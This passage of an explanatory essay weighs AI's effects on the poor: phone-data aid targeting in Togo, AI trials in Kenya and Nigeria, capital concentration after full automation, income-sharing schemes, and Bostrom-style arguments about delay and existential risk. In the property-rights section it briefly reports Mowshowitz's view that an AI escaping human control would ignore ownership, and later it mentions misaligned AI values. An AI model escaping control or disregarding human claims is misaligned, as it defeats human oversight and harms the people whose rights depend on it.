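4. People applied by dialling a number on any basic phone and entering their voter details. Those whom the algorithm ranked as poorest received money through their phones.

An exclusion error occurs when an aid programme fails to reach someone it was meant for. Aiken and colleagues calculated how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss, both in the rural programme and in a hypothetical nationwide one.

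| Method of choosing | Poorest missed, rural programme | Poorest missed, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone data | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Full register with a list of household assets | – | 46% |
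| Full register with a well-fitted poverty formula | – | 37% |

The phone data cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21% compared with the two geographic methods the government had considered. The larger figure is for the rural programme that actually took place, where errors fell from 67% to 53%. Errors were 9 to 35% higher with the phone data than with a full social register, which the researchers could simulate only for the whole country. Togo had no such register and no time to build one during a pandemic, and a real register would go out of date and do worse than the last row of the table shows.

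The algorithm was therefore the best choice available for the job, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. In the nationwide simulation, paying farm workers first, a rule that needs no AI, did slightly better. Phone data helps most where people live in similar places and do similar work, because the simple rules don't separate them. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision (the share of recipients who were poor) fell by 10 to 14%, which nearly cancelled the gain over targeting by geography.

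### People without a phone

The algorithm could rank only people who used a phone. In 2018–19, 71% of men in rural Togo owned one, but only 33% of women. Some people without one could use their own SIM card in a relative's phone, and 77% of rural households had at least one phone. The researchers found that the algorithm did not wrongly rank women as too rich more often than men, but the scheme could still have been harder for women to enter.

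Other people missed out at other stages. About 35% of the poor voters in the eligible areas tried to register. Of everyone who tried, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The algorithm then selected 47% of the poorest. If these stages were independent, the programme would have reached about 12% of the poorest people. They overlap, so the true figure may be different. By the same rough calculation, a perfect algorithm would have raised the share to only 25%, and a campaign to help people register might have done as much good.

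The cash itself did help. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), by the same researchers, describes a randomised trial in which some of the people selected by the algorithm were paid earlier than others. In a telephone survey, those who had been paid reported better food security and mental health, and felt better off. The trial tested the effect of the payments rather than the algorithm, and the results would have been much the same if clerks had chosen the recipients.

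The researchers also tried to detect the improvement from phone records, but the records could only separate richer people from poorer ones, not show that a poor family was eating somewhat better than before. A government that relied on them alone might have concluded that its programme had no effect.

Cash is an old remedy for hunger, and AI improved only one part of delivering it, deciding quickly whom to pay. The rural programme still needed its budget of about $4 million. People had to do the survey, run the phone-payment network and persuade two phone companies to hand over their customers' records, which raises privacy concerns. Keeping such payments going after an emergency would take a permanent budget and fresh surveys, and the government had already ended the Lomé programme before the rural one began.

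### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Running a small business is a much less well-defined task than choosing recipients, and a chatbot had mixed results in helping with it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. About half, chosen at random, could ask for advice over WhatsApp from an assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The others received an ordinary business guide.

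On average, the assistant made no difference to revenue and profit. But owners who had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with it, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If a strong trader earned $200 a month and a weak one $100, changes of that size would leave them with $230 and $92, so the strong trader would earn two and a half times as much as the weak one instead of twice as much. The strong trader would gain $30 and the weak one would lose $8, so a prioritarian would count this example as a loss overall only if a dollar mattered nearly four times as much to the weak trader as to the strong one.

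It is uncertain why the weaker owners did worse. An early version of the paper suggested that they had asked about harder problems. A later version found that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, and attributed the gap to which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. A chatbot may offer ten reasonable ideas, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and an owner with thin margins can lose money on the wrong one. Both explanations come from looking back through the data, so neither is firm.

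GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might ask about margins before recommending a price cut, so the result is weak evidence about what AI advice can do today. It is better evidence that equal access to a tool doesn't necessarily bring equal gains, even before counting the people who don't use AI at all.

### Newer trials in schools, start-ups and clinics

A trial in Nigeria with the same generation of AI had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025), a World Bank study, tested six weeks of after-school English lessons in which secondary pupils worked with a GPT-4 chatbot while teachers guided them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short programme. Pupils of all abilities gained, but girls and those who had started with better marks gained most, so the stronger pupils still pulled ahead. The teachers' guidance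 may partly explain why the weaker pupils did not fall back here, since the Kenyan owners had nobody to help them judge the advice.

Rembrand Koning, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, has since tested a different kind of help with 515 start-ups. In the experiment, described in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), some of the start-ups learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. They found 44% more uses for it than the others and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue, though the gains were concentrated among the most successful. Fast-growing start-ups are very different from market stalls, but the experiment suggests that people may need to be shown where AI is useful as well as given access to it.

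In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested an assistant that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the groups, perhaps because most people who visit such clinics recover anyway. OpenAI made the underlying model and helped run the study, so an independent trial would be useful.

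In the Kenyan businesses and clinics, AI helped mainly by bringing existing knowledge to people who could not easily consult an expert. Early on, Penda's clinicians ignored many of the AI's warnings, and managers had to coach staff to take them seriously. Patients also have to be able to reach the clinic and pay for medicine to benefit from a correct diagnosis, and business owners need money to act on good advice.

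## Inequality after full automation: Trammell and Patel's argument and the UN's warning

The Kenyan owners who got an AI adviser were all given the same one, but those already doing well gained most. The gap could grow far wider if machines learned to do every job, because people who own nothing could no longer earn wages either. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that almost everything would then eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. They make no claim about when that will be.

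Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. He reasoned that the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. Most economists thought he had misread history. Trammell and Patel agree that he was wrong about the past, but they think AI will make him right about the future.

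### Why saving by the rich has raised wages

Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's chair or factory equipment. In rich countries, its owners have received 20 to 40% of national income, and workers have received the rest.

When the rich save more and buy more machines, each extra machine earns less than the one before because there are too few workers to run them all, just as a carpenter with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. Workers become more valuable because each has more equipment. Saving by the rich has therefore lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which kept Piketty's spiral from starting.

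How strong this correction is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5. In the standard model, for an economy where capital starts with a third of all income,

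capital income ÷ wages = ½ × (machines per worker)^(1 − 1/elasticity)

where machines per worker start at 1. The table shows what follows as machines multiply, with the economy's total income set at 100 at the start.

| Elasticity and number of machines | Total wages | Total capital income | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 67 | 33 | 33% |
| 0.5, four times as many machines | 119 | 15 | 11% |
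| 0.5, a hundred times as many | 149 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2, four times as many machines | 89 | 89 | 50% |
| 2, a hundred times as many | 267 | 1,333 | 83% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners who build four times as many machines end up with less than half their former income. With an elasticity of 2, their income keeps growing and their share moves towards 100%. Workers still do well in the last row, where their share of income falls but their wages are four times what they were. Wages would collapse only if robots could do everything a person does for less than the person's cost of living.

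Almost all the evidence suggests the elasticity is below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust for the United States. But those studies measured machines that needed people to run them, so they provide little evidence about robots that can run without them.

### How fortunes would pull apart

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For company shares it is probably well above 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of listed shares and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which automated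 factories couldn't use for production.

Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates, and small differences compound. Suppose two people each own $1 million and earn 10% a year. If one saves 80% of that income and the other saves 40%, their fortunes grow by 8% and 4% a year.

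| | Saves 80% | Saves 40% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| After 50 years | $47 million | $7 million | 7 |
| After 100 years | $2.2 billion | $51 million | 44 |

If the person who saved more also earned 12%, that fortune would reach $9.6 billion. Large investors often earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into young companies before the public can. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Someone who starts with no wealth earns nothing at any rate of return, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

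Today a talented founder can become richer than an heir, and an heir who squanders a fortune can get a job. Both depend on people being paid for their work. If the best entrepreneurs are AI systems, the owners of those systems collect the rewards, and a family that spends its capital can never earn it back.

### A tax with nowhere to hide

Like Piketty, Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital in every country. They would tax large inheritances especially, because roughly half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend, so taxing it should discourage saving less than taxing other capital would. Land and other natural resources are also attractive to tax because owners can't move them abroad, but they earn only about 5% of world income, so the tax could not raise more than that.

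Trammell and Patel admit that a capital tax would slow growth more than it does now, because growth would depend on how much people save. The tax also has to be global. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after about eight years. At 100% a year, which self-copying factories might reach, this would take about seven months. A tax haven could then outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Their only hope for a global tax, which they call tenuous, is that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises.

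### Does labour's share really fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel's endpoint requires unlikely conditions. He explains that people keep adding machines only while a new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward its owner for waiting. He puts that reward at 3 to 5% a year. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because next year's version is better, so a machine would have to earn about 33% of its price every year, however many others there were.

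The table on elasticity illustrates this. With an elasticity of 2, the return on each machine falls as machines multiply, but never below a third of its starting level. If machines initially earn 50% of their price a year, the return falls to 33% when there are four times as many. Savers then stop adding machines, and capital's share stays at 50%. If machines initially earn more than 100% a year, the return never falls to 33%, and capital's share heads for 100%. So the disagreement is largely about whether a robot factory could pay for itself within about a year. Nobody knows, and better technology would make new machines more productive but also make old ones obsolete sooner.

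People might also keep paying for human work. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, discuss the "relational sector", services that customers value because a person provides them. If people who grow rich spend more and more of their income on human nurses, teachers and musicians, labour's share could stay steady or even rise. Trammell and Patel reply that their argument doesn't require every job to be automated, only that most customers accept the machine's version as a fairly close substitute.

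Albrecht argues persuasively that labour's share of income could stop falling well above zero. But he accepts that capital's share could reach 70 or 80%. If capital ownership stayed as it is now, that would produce far more inequality than any rich country has today.

### Who would really pay a capital tax?

Albrecht also objects that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax. If the government takes 20% of the income from capital, machines must earn 6.25% before tax. Savers therefore fund fewer machines until the return reaches that level, and with fewer machines, wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it. In this model, workers lose more in wages than the tax raises, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

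This is a strong argument against a heavy capital tax while most people still live on wages. It is weaker in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where returns stay well above the minimum savers require. A tax could then take part of the return without stopping investment, and there would be few wages for it to reduce. In *Dos Capital*, a reply on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Albrecht applies a model in which machines replace some labour to a world where they have replaced all of it.

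Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose a sequence of taxes that fits both points. Governments, which now rely mainly on taxing wages, could switch to taxing consumption when wages dwindle, and to taxing capital only when autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of what the economy produces. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but they worry that it would let ownership, and the power that comes with it, concentrate.

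### Would anyone respect the deeds?

All of this assumes that people still own the machines. Mowshowitz thinks that in a world of AI systems far more capable than people, this assumption is the one most likely to fail. He argues that if the law let AI systems own property, they would soon own most of it, because they would be the best investors. If the law didn't, they would find it hard to trade, and the economy would run badly. An AI that had escaped human control would have no reason to respect anyone's shares. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who compares such ownership claims to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon and waving it at the sea.

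Property rights have always depended on who holds power. In 1953, for example, Taiwan's government forced landlords to sell land for redistribution to tenant farmers. Today's shareholders may therefore end up with less than Trammell and Patel suppose, but weak property rights would not help the poor unless the people or machines in charge cared about them. The objection is mostly a reason to settle who controls advanced AI before arguing over who gets the income.

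### Does it matter if everyone is rich?

Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would be a problem if everything else went well. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies. Mowshowitz says Patel would object to heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else had $10 million a year. A prioritarian would mostly side with Mowshowitz, and an egalitarian with Patel.

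The tax needed to make everyone comfortable might be small. World output is a little over $110 trillion a year. If automation multiplied it by ten, a 2% tax would raise about $22 trillion, or roughly $2,700 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. That is more than the average income in sub-Saharan Africa today. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the possibility that a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, would let even the poor live in luxury.

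But the same essay suggests, and Amodei also fears, that people will lose their influence once nobody needs their work, and then the money might not come. Mowshowitz calls any such payments charity once the recipients have no leverage, and he agrees that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power. A small tax could end poverty in a very rich world, but only if those with the power to refuse it agreed to it.

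### Carvalho's case that growth itself could fail

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) treats growth as the easy part and says the central challenge is sharing the gains widely. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is less sure there will be gains to share. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he describes a worst case in which AI makes most people poorer and total output shrinks. He presents this as unlikely but bad enough to plan for.

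Part of Carvalho's argument concerns skills. A student might give up on learning programming after AI goes from beating half of all programmers to beating 85% of them. If many others do the same, the next group of programmers will be weaker, so the same AI will beat 95% of them without having improved, and firms will replace more people. Young people also learn habits and skills from working adults around them, so the damage spreads through neighbourhoods. The closest precedent Carvalho gives is the collapse of skills and customs in indigenous societies under colonial rule.

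Losing human skills would not by itself stop growth if machines could do the work instead. Output would fall only if AI were good enough to discourage people from learning but not good enough to do the work they used to do. That could happen for a time in some trades, but it seems unlikely to last as AI improves.

His argument about the state is stronger. Tax revenue from wages would fall just when more people needed help, and governments would have to bargain with AI companies for money. Rich families might even stop trading with everyone else. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays tax on the profits, and buys food and services from other people. If it could convert the factory to make robots that grew its food and did its housework, there would be no sales to tax. Measured GDP would shrink even though the family lived better.

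In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, elites gave workers votes, schools and pensions partly because they feared revolution and needed healthy, educated employees. Carvalho thinks robots and AI surveillance could remove both reasons. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, arguing that redistribution would become easier in a democracy because governments would no longer need to let people keep large fortunes as a reward for hard work. But their argument applies only if democracy survives, and Carvalho gives reasons to think it might not. He wants stricter competition policy, some legislators chosen by lottery, and national AI systems in countries outside the United States, all before the AI companies become too powerful to resist.

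### The end of cheap labour as a way out of poverty

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers and few machines, so importing equipment and know-how could raise output quickly. Suppose an hour of sewing costs $15 in America and $1 in Bangladesh. A clothing company has good reason to build its factory in Bangladesh, where its demand for workers then pushes up wages. If a robot can do the same work for 50 cents an hour anywhere, the company gains nothing from Bangladesh's low wages and may prefer to build near its customers.

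Trammell and Patel conclude that each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. A country that started with a twentieth of America's capital per person would still have about a twentieth of America's income per person, even if both grew at the 20% a year in Amodei's dream scenario.

Oil, sunlight or minerals might help some poor countries. American firms already build data centres in the Gulf states because energy is plentiful there. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Robot factories could also move to places with few skilled workers. If an American company filled part of Niger with solar panels and robots, Niger's GDP would soar, but most of the income would go to shareholders abroad. Niger's government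 could tax the factories, but the company might then build the next ones elsewhere.

### The UN's warning about the next few years

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) expects countries to grow apart for a different reason, and much sooner. Its *The Next Great Divergence*, published in December 2025, reports that two in three people in some rich countries already use AI tools, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries. Nearly 70% of the 1.2 billion AI users lived in developing countries, but that group includes populous middle-income countries, so the figure is weak evidence about AI use in the poorest ones.

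The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries faster and faster, while the gap in how intensively people use them has widened. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, cites their work in his slides for *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) and sees a danger that AI, which is spreading quickly, will follow the same pattern. Fewer than one in five rural people in the region can use basic spreadsheet functions, and South Asian women are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone.

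The gains also depend on what people do for a living. UNDP thinks AI could add about two percentage points to the region's yearly growth, but Schellekens puts the productivity gain at 3 to 5% in finance and below 1% in farming. In poor countries, a larger share of workers farm and a smaller share work in finance. When AI replaces workers, it tends to replace those in offices and call centres first. That threatens the Philippines, which has a large call-centre industry serving other countries and less money than rich countries for retraining. Garment workers may be safer for now, because current AI affects manual jobs least.

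UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could erode the progress many poorer countries have made over half a century in narrowing the gap with richer ones. UNDP doesn't think this is inevitable, and recommends electricity, internet access, training and shared AI models. These would help with poor countries using too little AI, which is the problem UNDP describes, but would help less with the unequal ownership of machines that Trammell and Patel describe. If Malawians used AI as much as Americans do, Americans would still own far more of the machines. The claim that the worst-off would gain most from launching superintelligence early therefore depends on someone giving them a share.

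### Plans for sharing the income

Several proposals would give people an income that doesn't depend on work. They differ most in whether they would also pay people outside the countries that own the machines.

To build a public wealth fund, a government buys shares, or takes them from companies in place of tax, and spends the returns on its citizens. Since 1982, Alaska's oil fund has paid every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Norway's fund invests abroad and is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Such a fund gives people ownership as well as income, which addresses part of Trammell and Patel's worry about power, as long as voters control the government that runs the fund.

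**Windfall commitments.** In 2020 researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose a company pledges 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion. If it made $2 trillion in profit one year, it would give away $180 billion. That is only $22 for each person in the world, but over $200 each if it all goes to the roughly 800 million poorest. Making the promise early costs little, because few companies expect to earn that much, but companies can later abandon it. OpenAI once limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the limit with ordinary shares, and the non-profit kept about a quarter of the company.

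Under a basic income, everyone in a country receives the same regular payment, whether or not they work. Taxpayers cover the cost, though foreign donors can do so instead. GiveDirectly, the charity that worked with Togo's government, has given thousands of Kenyan villagers about 75 cents a day in a long-running trial. Paying that much to everyone in sub-Saharan Africa would cost around $350 billion a year, more than all the official aid rich countries now give worldwide.

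**Google DeepMind's proposals.** Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, describes the institute as asking how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth. In an essay it published, *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and democratic power, their practicality, and whether they would still work if AI developed differently than expected. A related Google DeepMind paper with the same title used an automated evaluation by several AI agents to compare 24 measures, and recommends a negative income tax together with industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, if someone earns less than a threshold, the state pays them part of the difference. With a threshold of $20,000 and a rate of 50%, someone with no income would receive $10,000, and someone earning $10,000 would receive $5,000. This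 costs less than paying everyone and would be useful even if AI replaced only some workers, but it needs a tax office that knows what people earn. That would be very hard in India, where an estimate cited by UNDP puts 88% of jobs in the informal economy.

**Universal high income.** In a conversation with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023, Elon Musk predicted that AI would bring a "universal high income" rather than a basic one, with plenty of goods and services for everybody. He expected this to result from abundance but did not explain who would pay for it. Cheaper goods would help people who have some money, but people with no income still couldn't buy food.

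| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | People outside the leading countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global capital tax | Owners of capital everywhere | People with little capital | Covered only if governments agree to send money abroad |
| Public wealth fund | The state, or companies that hand over shares | Its citizens | Covered only by a fund of their own |
| Windfall commitment | An AI company's shareholders | Whomever the company chooses | Covered if the company wishes |
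| Basic income | Taxpayers or donors | Everyone in the country | Not covered without foreign money |
| Negative income tax | Taxpayers | Residents with low incomes | Not covered without foreign money |
| Universal high income | Not specified | Everyone, in principle | Not specified |

National plans could leave enormous gaps between countries. If the American economy grew tenfold and the government divided 2% of annual output among Americans alone, each would receive about $17,600 a year, and a Kenyan would receive nothing. Companies' commitments to share windfall profits could reach Kenya with the least negotiation, because a company can send money there without asking Congress, but they are also the easiest to abandon. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become more valuable than ever, though they call the hope of it even more utopian than a global tax.

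A poor country could try to protect itself by following Trammell and Patel's advice to individuals to acquire capital as early as possible. Norway did so with its oil money. Malawi has about 21 million people, and a fund worth $1,000 for each of them would cost $21 billion, more than its economy produces in a year. To buy foreign shares now, its government would have to take money from clinics and schools that its people already need.

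## Bostrom's 2003 argument that delay and stagnation are themselves losses

A national fund for Malawi would take money from people alive now to benefit their grandchildren. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, looked much further ahead. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that for every second advanced technology is delayed, more than ten trillion people will never live.

### Ten trillion lives a second

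Stars are burning with nobody nearby to use their energy. An advanced civilisation could settle around them, so each year of delay wastes energy that could have supported people. Bostrom makes a rough estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars:

1. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time.
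2. If each of them lived for about a century, a century of delay would cost 10²³ lives.
3. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second costs more than 10¹³ lives, or ten trillion.

Bostrom considers this estimate conservative, because minds might also run on computers powered by the stars. In that case, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second. The exact number matters little to his argument as long as it is huge. He assumes that these lives would be worth living and that lives count equally regardless of when they occur.

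This is the same kind of loss as the one estimated for a delayed Green Revolution, except that the people who lose out would never exist. It seems to follow that making technology arrive one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

### Why Bostrom still puts safety first

Bostrom rejects that conclusion. A delay costs only the years it lasts, while extinction costs the whole future, and galaxies last for billions of years. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, then

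longest delay worth accepting = reduction in existential risk × 1 billion years

Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom tells utilitarians who hold the impersonal view to make safety their "priority number one, two, three and four". Other writers have largely followed him. According to the encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, they often use that phrase for the value lost through extinction rather than through delay.

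Bostrom's conclusion depends on the present danger being temporary, because the calculation assumes that humanity has a very long future if it survives. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, outlines the philosopher David Thorstad's challenge to this assumption. If the risk stays high in every century, humanity probably won't last long whatever people do in this one. With a one in six chance of catastrophe per century, those who survive this century can expect about five more. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about five years of delay, rather than 10 million.

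On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who exist, by about 40 years each on average. Bostrom compares this to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. He adds that some people alive today might live to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, if it stops ageing in time. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, and the benefits could be enormous. People therefore have a reason to want the technology sooner, which they would have to weigh against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

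### Permanent stagnation

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four kinds based on "technological maturity", which means close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irreparably bad, for example by letting machines without consciousness replace people.
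- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe because he defines such catastrophes by the potential lost rather than the number of deaths. If 10 billion people lived on Earth in every century for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ lives in total. He estimates that our supercluster could hold a million times that many people at once.

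But those 10¹⁷ people could all be well fed, because ending hunger depends more on money, peace and known remedies than on technological maturity, and a stagnant world could in principle have all three. Stagnation is therefore a catastrophe mainly on the impersonal view. Someone who cares most about the poor might prefer stagnation to a flawed realisation in which a few families own every machine for ever.

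### What would make a halt last for ever

A decision not to build AGI only delays it unless the decision binds every country and every later generation. Japan's rulers, for example, shut out most foreigners in the 1630s, but the rest of the world kept inventing, and American warships forced the country open in the 1850s.

Suppose a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of ending in any given year. It would last 100 years on average, and the chance of it lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a 100-year delay is worth accepting if it reduces existential risk by one in ten million.

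For a ban to last, then, the yearly chance of repeal would have to fall almost to zero. A world government might manage this if it could crush all opposition. *AI acceleration*, a pro-growth article in the newsletter Faster, please!, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls this possibility a "world in chains". Some people fear that enforcing a ban on AI would require such a government. That seems exaggerated while training the best models takes huge data centres, which inspectors can find, but it would become more plausible if a laptop were enough. Advanced AI could also help a dictator to watch everyone and do without soldiers who might mutiny, so building it could also lead to permanent stagnation.

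On the impersonal view, any chance that a ban becomes permanent counts heavily against it. A ban that cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points would still be worthwhile if it had a 2% chance of lasting forever, but not if it had a 10% chance. Nobody has good estimates of the risk reduction or the chance of permanence, but an expiry date would make permanence less likely.

### Growing out of danger

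Even a temporary delay leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) expresses the hope that safe, powerful AI could automate many ways of preventing other catastrophes. It might detect a new virus in sewage, for example, and design a vaccine within days.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more general case for speed. Philip Trammell also wrote the essay on capital with Patel, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment fund. In their simplest model, each level of technology carries some danger per year, and

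total risk = the sum, over all levels, of annual danger × years spent at that level

The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−total risk). If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.1% a year, people who take 100 years to pass through it face about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4.9% if they take 50 years. Faster growth may look reckless at the time because the danger rises sooner, but it also shortens the dangerous stage.

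If technology stops advancing, the danger never ends. With a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Going back to a safer time would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world returned to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

All this helps only if technology eventually makes the world safer. They expect it to because people can give up some consumption for safety, by banning a risky product or paying to watch for pandemics. In their worked example, the danger is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of possible consumption that people keep. If technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, that share halves, so they consume as much as before and the danger halves (2 × ¼ = ½).

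As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they buy more safety. The danger rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after similar curves for pollution. Indefinite survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough. If each doubling of consumption always added as much to welfare as the last, people would never buy enough safety to survive indefinitely.

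In this model, if the risk is 0.1% a year today and growth is 2%, the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65%. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom would accept a delay of 7 million years for that much added safety, but here it comes from going faster.

### Dangers that haste does not shorten

Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist. Building the first superintelligence may be more like Russian roulette, where the danger comes from pulling the trigger. If so, building it sooner wouldn't improve the odds, and never building it would avoid the danger. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite building an AI with "unknown but immediate impact" as an example of this kind of risk. They find that speed has an ambiguous effect on it. Faster growth can increase the risk if running several dangerous experiments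 at the same time is riskier than running them one after another.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article about Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, concludes that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". In the simple model, that is true of a permanent freeze, but a ten-year pause adds only ten years of exposure to risk. In the paper's December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still hold that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high.

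The case for speed also assumes that all technologies advance together. Speeding up vaccines while slowing the tools for engineering viruses would be safer than speeding up both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. This could happen with AI if models improved much faster than methods for controlling them.

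Finally, someone has to spend the new wealth on safety. In a forum discussion of an early draft, titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one critic objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The distribution of wealth matters too. If a few owners received most of the growth, average income would rise without making most people much richer, and most voters would be no more willing to give up income for safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone notices the danger, people may never take the precautions. In their model, a rational person would spend heavily on preventing extinction and in some cases would choose not to develop transformative AI.

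Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since in their model growth helps partly by bringing stricter rules sooner. Faster, please! nevertheless concludes from their work that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more careful lesson from similar economic models, which is that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth.

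### How much other risk could AI remove?

Whether to hurry depends on how dangerous AI is compared with other risks. Ord gave the following estimates for the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020), and discussed them in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020).

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
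| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other known dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

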